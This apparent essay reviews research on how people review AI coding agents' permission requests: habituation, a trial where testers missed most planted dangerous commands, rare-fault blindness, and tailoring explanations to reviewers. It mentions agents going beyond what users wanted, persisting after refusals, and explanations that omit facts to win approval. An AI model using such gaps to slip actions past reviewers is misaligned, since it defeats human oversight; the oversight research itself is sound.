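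For 47 of the students, the warning appeared with different colors, symbols or animations each time. At the end, they still refused 76% of risky apps, compared with 55% for students whose warning always looked the same. Changing the appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it. False alarms were equally common in both groups, so habituation probably caused much of the decline. In a separate five-day experiment, people's attention to warnings partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the overall loss.

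This is a problem for detailed explanations as well as short prompts. If every request has the same five rows in the same places, the requests look much alike, whatever the rows contain. Vance and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A developer could vary the appearance of approval requests at random, as in the app store, but it seems better to vary it by content, so that a request to delete live data doesn't look like a request to run the tests.

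### 1,053 testers and a planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people aren't reading. If 99 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans is also hard to interpret. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without spotting any danger, and plans are written in ordinary language and appear less often than prompts for single commands.

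Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software shouldn't treat them as a sign of what the user wants in future. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. Reviewers have less reason to read the next request if they learn that refusing achieves little.

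A better way to find out whether people read prompts is to plant a dangerous one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them, but not that it was about permission prompts. They caught 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's default automated check, caught 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap:

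| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Adding their review after the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

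Even early in a session, about 83% of the commands got through. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of that, so showing fewer prompts might not help much. The testers may have brought habits from other software, or they may have cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Developers working on their own code have more to lose and know better what a command should do, so they would probably catch more. Anthropic didn't vary the explanation, so we can't tell from the trial whether a better request would have helped.

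Anthropic sells the product whose automated check did so well, and the 89% doesn't show how many harmless commands the check would block. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version that blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. That miss rate is still far better than the testers', but it explains why Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

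### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in August and September 2026. It asked how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

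Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote weren't noticeably more careful about approving the agents' actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Developers who knew about the dangers of agents didn't review actions more closely either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that telling reviewers about past incidents is an unreliable way to get them to review actions closely. It doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people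 careless, because these developers may pay more attention to watching and interrupting the agent and less to individual approvals.

One exception was inspecting diffs. Developers who did this when reviewing code were less likely to approve four types of action without a close look:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files;
- accessing personal or confidential data;
- changing deployment, database or production settings;
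- running destructive or privileged commands.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This fits the maze experiments, in which people checked more when checking was easier. But it can't be the full explanation, because a diff doesn't normally show what happens when an agent reads a password file or runs a destructive command. Perhaps people who open diffs simply like to look at details. If so, showing a command's effects in a diff-like form would help them, but might not persuade anyone else to start looking. Wu, Wermke and colleagues leave future experiments to test whether previews of effects lead to closer review, and whether attention falls as requests accumulate.

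Developers reported these habits themselves, and approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake. For example, a reviewer doesn't need to study the fortieth request to run the same tests. The 61% therefore measures how common the habit is among careful code reviewers, not how often they approve something harmful.

### Why people miss rare faults

Most experiments on approval include many bad proposals so that researchers can measure what share of them people catch. Bad proposals are rare in daily work, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

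Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed that radiologists in a hospital's breast cancer screening service missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 X-rays in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. In that session, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, so those seven were visible on the X-rays.

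The two conditions differed in other ways, since one was real work and the other a laboratory session. But Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed the patients were real.

People seem to miss rare faults mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that making targets rarer can raise the share of them that people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more, while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets stays much the same. Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for common or rare targets and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

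Demanding more evidence when faults are rare can be quite reasonable. In the earlier example, 1 in 10 proposals was harmful, and the reviewer did best to reject everything the automatic check flagged. Take the same check (it flags 80% of harmful proposals and 10% of fine ones) and the same scores (1 point for approving a fine proposal, −20 for a harmful one), but suppose that only 1 in 1,000 proposals is harmful:

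| Out of 10,000 proposals | Fine | Harmful | Score if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 999 | 8 | 999 − 160 = 839 |
| Not flagged | 8,991 | 2 | 8,991 − 40 = 8,951 |

A sensible reviewer who can only approve or reject now approves everything, including the flagged proposals. The share of harmful proposals they catch falls from 80% to zero, even though neither the check nor the reviewer has become worse. A reviewer who could investigate each flagged proposal would find nothing wrong with more than 99% of them.

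Rejecting flagged proposals would be worthwhile again if approving a harmful one carried a penalty of more than about 125 points. More precise evidence could also make it worthwhile. If the check flagged only 1 in 1,000 fine proposals, about 10 of them would be flagged alongside the 8 harmful ones. An explanation has to be better at separating good proposals from bad ones when faults are rarer. A general note that "this command may delete files" would be useless if it also appeared on hundreds of harmless requests.

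Laboratory catch rates therefore probably overstate what reviewers would catch in daily use. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the proposals were malicious, and volunteers who saw the conventional prompt rejected 45% of the malicious ones. Anthropic's testers, who saw only one dangerous command per session, rejected it 13.6% of the time. The lower rate is what we would expect if rarity makes threats harder to catch, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to rarity.

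The size of the effect for reviewers at work is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the effect shrank or disappeared when nobody told people whether their answers were right. Reviewers often get no such feedback, because the harm from a bad approval may surface months later or never. But they may still learn that faults are rare from hundreds of approvals with no visible consequences.

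According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people find rare targets in the laboratory, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection improved only when the researchers inserted short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. This also made people report more targets that weren't there. An employer could copy this method by occasionally giving reviewers a run of fake proposals, many of them harmful, and telling them which ones they judged correctly. The reviewers would probably catch more harmful proposals afterwards but also reject more good ones.

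Adding more reviewers may not help if they decide by majority. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that combining several people's judgments reduced most errors, but in one experiment it didn't reduce misses of rare cases, because more than half of the individuals missed them. Suppose three people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, like Anthropic's testers, and decide independently. A majority vote would catch about 5%. If any one of them could stop the action, they would catch about 36%, but also block more harmless actions and spend three times as much time.

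### Do agents wear down their reviewers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes well beyond boredom with prompts. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system does more of the work, its operators lose practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared when it needs them most. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents in three steps:

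1. Agents produce more plans, actions and messages than anyone can follow, and the reviewer usually has their own work to do as well. They start approving by rule of thumb.
2. As the agent does more of the work, the reviewer loses the skills and the knowledge of the project that they would need to spot a mistake.
3. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If a tired reviewer approves anything that reads well, training may favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next reviewer less careful.

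They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The first has good support from the research on warnings and from Anthropic's trial. Evidence for the second comes mostly from research on older forms of automation, early studies of AI use and developers' accounts of their own experience. The third is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call a *potential* feedback loop. It could arise unintentionally if developers treat approval as a sign of quality. If users approve 97% of prompts whatever the prompts contain, those approvals are a poor guide to whether the agent did well.

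Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that better explanations will not solve the problem alone, because understanding them takes the same attention and skill that long use of agents wears down. Employers therefore have to provide some of the remedies, such as breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to output targets that penalize careful review. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, and giving a reviewer who misses one a break or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

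A good reply to their argument is that people don't have to review so many actions. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks, clear limits on what an agent may do without asking, and reviewing related actions together. Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS with the same aim. It holds back an agent's file changes for one final review.

The figures from Anthropic's earlier article give a rough idea of how much an automated check could help. Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, and that the check blocks 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about 8 harmful ones and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only these, they would see 48 requests instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be harmful instead of one in a thousand. Both habituation and the low-prevalence effect should then be much weaker. At the consequence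 view's median of 33 seconds each, the 48 requests would take less than half an hour to review, compared with 92 hours for all 10,000.

Under this arrangement, about 2 of the 10 harmful actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them. A person who sees only 48 of 10,000 actions will also know little about what the agent has been doing, which is Bainbridge's point. Each request therefore needs more background than one shown mid-session to a user who has followed every step. With so few requests, the reviewer would have time to read the extra background.

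Auto mode first sends a blocked action back to the agent, which usually looks for a safer route, and the user hears about it only in some cases. Anthropic also examined dangerous actions that auto mode's check had let through. In most of them, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user could have cleared that up in seconds. It would make sense to send the user a request whenever the check identifies a danger and has to infer consent, and to show the user's own words next to what the action would destroy.

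## How explanation should vary with the reviewer's expertise

The software company could send the request for the 1,240 deletions to either its database administrator or its customer support manager. The administrator knows that deleting an account can delete its invoices too, but has never heard of Contest Travel. The support manager spoke to Contest Travel last week, but doesn't know what else is deleted along with an account. Each could skip a part of the request that the other needs, so labeling one the expert and the other the novice doesn't help much.

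Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal, have a precise theory of how an explanation should depend on what the recipient already knows.

### The robot that tucks in its arm

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes an AI that justifies a plan only in terms of its own knowledge as delivering a soliloquy. People find a plan puzzling when their picture of the task, or *model*, differs from the AI's, so an explanation should correct the differences that cause the puzzlement. A model contains the starting situation, the goal, and each possible action's preconditions, effects and cost.

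Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, because otherwise it can topple over. To carry a block to another place, it plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, drive over and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the toppling will see the tucking as a wasted step. The two models differ in three ways:

| | Robot's model | Person's model |
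|---|---|---|
| Driving requires a tucked arm | Yes | No |
| Driving requires a lowered torso | Yes | No |
| Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso | Yes | No |

The robot could state all three facts, but the first is enough to win the person's agreement. Once the person knows that driving requires a tucked arm, they can't think of a shorter plan either. This is a *minimally complete explanation*, the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's own corrected model:

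$$\mathcal{E}_{\min} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{E}} |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi, M_H + \mathcal{E}) = C^{*}(M_H + \mathcal{E})$$

Here *π* is the plan, *M_H* is the person's model, and *M_H + E* is that model after the corrections *E*. *C* is the cost of the plan in the corrected model, and *C\** is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Every correction has to match the AI's model, so the AI can't win the person's agreement by inventing facts.

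### One more fact can undo the agreement

The person may later learn that driving also requires a lowered torso. Because they still believe that tucking affects only the arm, they would think the plan lacks a step and reject it, even though this fact and the one that first persuaded them are both true.

A *minimally monotonic explanation* prevents this. It is the smallest set of corrections that keeps the plan optimal whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about later. For the Fetch robot, the explanation is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it. The robot can leave out the requirement for a tucked arm, because the plan already includes tucking and would still be optimal if the person learned of that requirement later.

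Chakraborti and colleagues compared the sizes of these explanations on standard planning problems, after deleting random parts of the AI's model to create the person's:

| Type of problem | All differences | Minimally monotonic | Minimally complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Planetary rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Delivering packages | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

When most differences don't affect the plan, a short explanation saves a lot of reading. Protecting the reviewer against later surprises added at most three facts to the explanation in these tests. Those facts would usually be worth including in an approval request, because a reviewer who learns of them after approving may be too late to stop the action.

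But even a monotonic explanation guarantees only that no other fact in the AI's model would overturn it, and the theory assumes that the model is correct. Suppose the agent's model contains the rule that any account with "test" in its email address is a test account, and the support manager asks why the script deletes so many accounts. The agent could answer by stating the rule. That one-line explanation is minimally complete, because 1,240 is the correct number under the rule, and monotonic, because nothing else the agent knows would overturn the plan. The script would still delete Contest Travel's account, because the agent doesn't know that the company is a real customer, though the manager does.

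Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person could dispute the robot's model instead of correcting their own, but their definitions don't measure whether an explanation makes this easy. For a reviewer, that matters most, because surprise may reflect a misunderstanding or be the first sign that the agent is wrong. The request should therefore state the rule as an assumption, next to the names of the accounts it affects, even if the rule alone would be enough to get approval.

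### Working out what the reviewer doesn't know

The 2017 theory also assumes that the AI has an exact copy of the person's model, which no real agent has. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) estimates that person's model from the question they ask.

In one example, a rover on Mars could observe a sandstorm from a vantage point, but it proposes to return to base first. The operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the vantage point. The rover can answer that it needs a new battery pack to observe the storm for 30 minutes without interruption. If the operator designed the rover's decision software, the rover only needs to name the battery pack on board, because the designer knows that some packs wouldn't last.

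The software finds a suitable explanation like this:

1. It lists facts that the operator might not know, such as which tasks need the battery to be above 25%, 50% or 75%. Each combination of missing facts gives a simpler version of the rover's model, and so a different level of expertise.
2. The operator proposes an alternative, such as the direct route.
3. The software discards every version of the model in which the alternative would fail, since the operator evidently thinks it would work.
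4. Among the remaining versions, it takes those that lack the most facts and looks for the smallest set of additions that rules out the alternative in all of them. An explanation that works for the least informed operator also works for one who knows more.

In a simplified version of the problem, the rover can't take a rock sample unless its battery is above 75%. This rules out the direct route, whatever else the operator knows.

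A question such as "why not deactivate the accounts first?" would be just as revealing in an approval request, if the software let reviewers ask questions while the action is pending.

The method assumes that the reviewer's understanding is incomplete but not mistaken. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) show that similar software can still rule out a proposed alternative when the person has false beliefs, although the explanation may repeat a lot that they already know.

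Some reviewers have all the facts and still can't work out what follows from them. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes this gap in reasoning from a gap in knowledge. A database administrator who has the whole script and database has a gap in reasoning, while the support manager mostly lacks facts.

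For gaps in reasoning, *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) proposes simplifying the problem as far as possible without changing the answer. In its example, a robot chef says it can't bake a cake. A full explanation would cover thousands of possible arm movements and slips, but the kitchen has no whisk, so the cake would be impossible even if every movement went perfectly. The chef can leave out the movements and show the user a recipe that fails at the mixing step. Similarly, an administrator doesn't need to trace 1,240 deletions through the database if one example account shows how its invoices disappear.

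### Tests with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) followed up the 2017 paper by testing the theory in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building knows which corridors are blocked, while a commander outside has an old map.

First, 22 people played the robot and explained its route by marking corrections on the commander's map. The 12 who only had to show that the route was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. The 10 who were also told to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently produce the explanations the theory describes, but they didn't prefer them when they had few differences to report and no time limit.

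In the experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best available or merely workable. They could give up a few points to get an explanation. Those who asked for one mostly judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Participants were told that accepting an impossible route carried a heavy penalty, but none of the routes were impossible. The experiment therefore shows that people understood the explanations, but not whether they would have caught a bad plan.

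A reviewer who knows everything relevant may still want confirmation. People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map and, under the theory, they had nothing to learn. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the effort of checking a route and partly to scoring that rewarded caution.

Simplified explanations seem to be easier on people. In the 2021 work by Sreedharan and colleagues, people given simplified explanations finished the task faster than those given full detail and rated its mental demand lower, at 1.4 versus 2.9 on a weighted workload scale.

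### Knowing databases, knowing this database, knowing this agent

The planning theory treats expertise as a list of known facts. For reviewers of AI agents, it is more useful to separate expertise by what it is about:

| Expertise in | In the database example | A mistake it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | How databases delete linked records | The script also deletes invoices |
| The affected system | This company's customers, naming rules and backups | Contest Travel is on the list |
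| The AI's errors | What went wrong with this agent's earlier scripts | The agent trusted an outdated guide again |

A consultant with 20 years of database experience could be new to the company, and a support manager may know every customer without ever having seen the agent's work. A system that records one "expertise level" per person would misjudge both of them.

Most experiments have compared people by their expertise in the subject. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether tutors' replies praised students effectively. An AI based on GPT-4 labeled each reply as effective or not, and the researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also gave written reasons or highlighted parts of the reply.

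| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right with the AI's label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong when the AI's label was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong when the AI's label was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Right with the label and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Wrong when the AI's label was wrong, with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Wrong when the AI's label was right, with written reasons | 15.6% | 11.5% |

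Tutors followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Because it was usually right, this made them slightly less accurate overall. Written reasons made both groups follow the AI more, and the remaining differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

Whether such resistance is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of error does. These rates imply that, over 100 replies shown with only the AI's label, tutors would accept about 2 fewer wrong labels than non-tutors but overrule about 6 more correct ones. That would reduce harm overall if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which seems unlikely for feedback on praise but quite likely for deleting customers.

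The experiment is weaker evidence about expertise than its title suggests. Without AI, the tutors did no better than the other participants, perhaps because everyone had just completed a short training module on effective praise. They were also young, with an average age of 22. The results may show the effect of having more confidence than others but no more skill.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Wrong advice also misleads clinicians, who are much more skilled at their task. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from short case descriptions. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. A deliberately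 biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with highlights. The highlights didn't significantly help clinicians notice the bias, although some highlights marked parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with physicians from other specialties. Markings on the X-ray helped the non-radiologists considerably more than the radiologists. The study tested only correct advice, so the markings might also make non-radiologists more likely to accept wrong advice.

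Doctors who have been taught about AI can still be misled by a language model's recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues had 44 physicians who had completed a course on AI diagnose six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those physicians scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Knowing in general that AI makes mistakes evidently wasn't enough for them to identify which recommendations to doubt.

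Experts seem to resist bad advice best when they can work out an answer themselves from the information in front of them. This would explain the earlier result on pictures of birds, where people did better than the AI and the two together did better than either alone. Expertise offers less protection when the error is in something the expert doesn't look at. An administrator who has approved hundreds of clean-up scripts will recognize the pattern immediately, and so may not ask where this script's rule came from. For such a reviewer, the request should emphasize what differs from the usual case and leave out the general explanation of deleting rows.

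### Code that its owner can't recognize

Knowledge of a particular system also goes out of date, and coding agents can speed this up. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so that the students had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own code:

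| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in your code? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the first question, so agent users could barely recognize code they had submitted minutes earlier. They were about as good as the others at predicting the effect of a change, perhaps because those questions were easy or because they had watched the game run. Agent users also completed more of the original task. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, though agent users started with better code that they understood less.

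Students who knew more about web programming understood their code better in both groups, but this knowledge didn't make up for not having written the code. Students who used the agent produced equally accurate programs whether they knew a little or a lot, so an accurate program didn't show that a student could review the next change.

Students who reviewed the agent's edits still scored lower on comprehension than the average chatbot user. The seven who accepted changes file by file scored 77.7%, compared with 61.5% for the six who let edits through automatically. Both groups were tiny, and the students who reviewed edits also had stronger backgrounds.

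The participants were students working on one short task, and professionals who work on a codebase for years may retain more. But the result suggests that authorship records can overstate a reviewer's expertise. A project's history may list a developer as the author of the billing code, although an agent wrote most of it and the developer pressed "accept". If the software then skips the background it assumes an author knows, the developer will miss information they never learned.

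### Asking, guessing and covering every possibility

The simplest way for software to estimate what a reviewer knows is to ask. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, and self-ratings across both groups accounted for about a third of the variation in measured comprehension. Self-ratings are therefore accurate enough to help decide whether to offer more background, but not to justify hiding a warning.

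The software can also ask the reviewer about specific facts. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a rescue robot that is uncertain about four points of its commander's knowledge, which gives 16 possible models of what the commander knows. The robot could give one explanation that works for all 16, but it would include facts the commander already knows, which is annoying and may reduce trust. It could instead start by asking whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If so, the plan already makes sense and the robot doesn't need to explain anything more.

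Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this can amount to lying by omission, because the robot uses gaps in the commander's knowledge to keep its explanation short. The technique could be badly misused in an approval request. If the support manager doesn't know that deleting the accounts also deletes their invoices, the deletion may look fine, and software designed only to get agreement would not need to mention the invoices.

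Another option is to observe the reviewer. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a robot that explains an action only when it differs from what a particular user would expect next. A user who told the robot to clean the kitchen needs no explanation when it drives there, but a housemate who didn't hear the order might. This would work well for an agent's users, since the software has a record of who gave each instruction. It would work less well for harmful actions that look routine, such as running `make clean` in a workspace where that command deletes the source code.

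### Detail on demand or automatic tailoring

A developer can avoid most of the guesswork about a reviewer's expertise by giving everyone the same short explanation and letting them ask for more detail. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) proposes that a robot first give a brief reason for an action, then more detail if the person asks, with levels suited to a bystander, an operator or a programmer. It also proposes automatically adjusting explanations to the person's experience, and using explanations written by experts when the software assigns low confidence to its own.

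A wrong guess in automatic tailoring removes a fact without leaving any sign that it is missing. With layers, reviewers can at least see that each layer exists, but they may not open the one that matters because they don't know they need it. The support manager has no reason to open a panel labeled "cascading deletes", however important its contents.

Leaving out what people already know may also save them less effort than it seems to. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compares complete explanations of an AI's behavior with explanations of only how it differed from behavior the person already knew. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were no longer than the others, and no worse when they were longer. A list of differences can be shorter, but readers have to recall the behavior they already knew to make sense of it.

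The best compromise is probably to tailor the wording, order and background to the reviewer, but to show everyone the facts that could reverse the decision. Here, those facts are that invoices disappear, that 30 of the accounts have made payments, and that nobody knows how the billing system will respond. The warning about invoices takes a few seconds to read for an administrator who already knows about them, but without it a manager could approve the loss of 310 invoices by accident.

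### The administrator and the support manager

For the 1,240 deletions, the software could present the same facts to both reviewers like this:

| Fact | Database administrator | Support manager |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | "30 matched accounts have payments. Support can confirm whether they are real" | The 30 names at the top of the screen, with the question "Are any of these real customers?" |
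| Invoices | "The delete cascades to 310 rows in the invoices table" | "310 past invoices will disappear, and staff won't be able to look them up" |
| Selection rule | The line of the script that matches "test", and the 2021 guide it came from | "The AI assumed that any email address containing 'test' belongs to a test account" |
| Backup | The log of last night's restoration | "The company has a working copy of the data from last night" |
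| Billing system | "Not tested: the trial had no connection to billing" | "Nobody has checked whether the billing system will react, for example by emailing customers" |

The manager's version has more detail about the customers than the administrator's, because the manager can check a name in a second and the administrator would have to look it up. The same fact can take one person much longer to check than another, so the request should show each fact to the person who can check it quickly.

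Even with the right wording, neither reviewer can judge the whole request. If there is only a single "approve" button, the administrator may guess about the customers and the manager may guess about the database. The company could instead have the manager approve the list of accounts and the administrator approve running the script on exactly that list. If only the administrator is available, they should be able to approve the technical part and forward the 30 names to support. The script should stay on hold until someone who knows the customers has answered.

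## How explanation should vary with the sensitivity of the work

The administrator and the support manager wouldn't need to study the agent's script for long if it ran on a practice copy of the database, because a mistake would waste a few minutes. On the live database, the same mistake could delete real customers. *Sensitivity* is how much harm a wrong action could do and how hard it would be to undo. A request should explain more as sensitivity rises, but each addition takes time to review, so it helps to estimate when the extra reading is worthwhile.

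### What makes work sensitive

Sensitivity depends on the size of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it affects, and whether the work involves confidential information.

Reversibility is often harder to judge than it looks. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the company. Changes can also be hard to reverse if they trigger obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The software company could restore Contest Travel's account from last night's backup, but that wouldn't recall an email the billing system had already sent telling the firm that its contract was over.

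Small harms add up when they affect many people. A mistaken email that takes two minutes from each of 10,000 customers wastes about 333 hours. The reviewer who approved it loses none of that time, and an employer that counts only its own losses will put too little effort into reviewing such emails.

Confidentiality needs separate attention because an agent can leak information without changing any files. If an agent reads the payroll file and posts someone's salary in the company chat, a list of changed files would be empty. The company can delete the message, but people who read it will still know the salary.

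IMDA lists these kinds of harm separately from the factors that make a mistake more likely, such as a complex task, the AI's freedom to choose its own steps, or exposure to outside content that could contain hidden instructions. A reviewer needs to know both how severe a mistake would be and how likely it is, since a disastrous mistake that almost never happens may deserve less attention than a moderate one that happens every week.

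### When a fuller request is worth the time

A fuller request costs reading time on every proposal but prevents harm only on the bad ones. It may also lead reviewers to reject more good proposals. It is worthwhile when

$$p \times L \times \Delta d \;>\; (1-p) \times F \times \Delta f + \Delta t$$

Here *p* is the chance that a proposal is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *F* is the loss from wrongly rejecting a good proposal. *Δd* and *Δf* are the additional shares of harmful and good proposals that reviewers reject when they see the fuller request, and *Δt* is the additional reading time. The left side is the average loss avoided per proposal, and the right side is the average loss added by wrong rejections and reading time. *L*, *F* and *Δt* have to be in the same unit, such as hours of work.

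The experiment with four approval interfaces provides some numbers. Compared with the conventional prompt, the consequence view led people to reject 30.8 percentage points more of the malicious proposals and 5.8 points more of the legitimate ones, and the median decision took 16.9 seconds longer. Suppose that a wrong rejection costs 300 seconds, which is roughly the time it takes to tell the agent what to change and read its second attempt. If 1% of proposals are harmful, the cost per proposal is

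$$0.99 \times 300 \times 0.058 + 16.9 \approx 34.1 \text{ seconds}$$

and the benefit is 0.01 × 0.308 × *L*. The two are equal when *L* is about 11,100 seconds, or 3.1 hours. The fuller request is therefore worthwhile for any action that could cause more than about 3.1 hours of work. If only 0.1% of proposals are harmful, the threshold is about 31 hours.

About half of the 34.1 seconds comes from wrong rejections rather than reading. If reviewers could correct a proposal in one minute instead of five, the threshold at 1% would fall from 3.1 hours to 1.8. Making rejected proposals easier to fix is another way to reduce the time spent on detailed requests.

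These thresholds are rough. The rates are raw rates from Hossain and colleagues, not adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios. The times are medians, but the rule requires averages, which a few very slow decisions can raise considerably. Most importantly, half of the proposals were malicious, far more than reviewers normally see. If the fuller request helped reviewers with harmful proposals only a quarter as much in daily work, the threshold at 1% would be about 12 hours.

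A company also has to estimate *p*. It could start by counting how often people have had to undo similar actions, although this misses any harm that nobody noticed.

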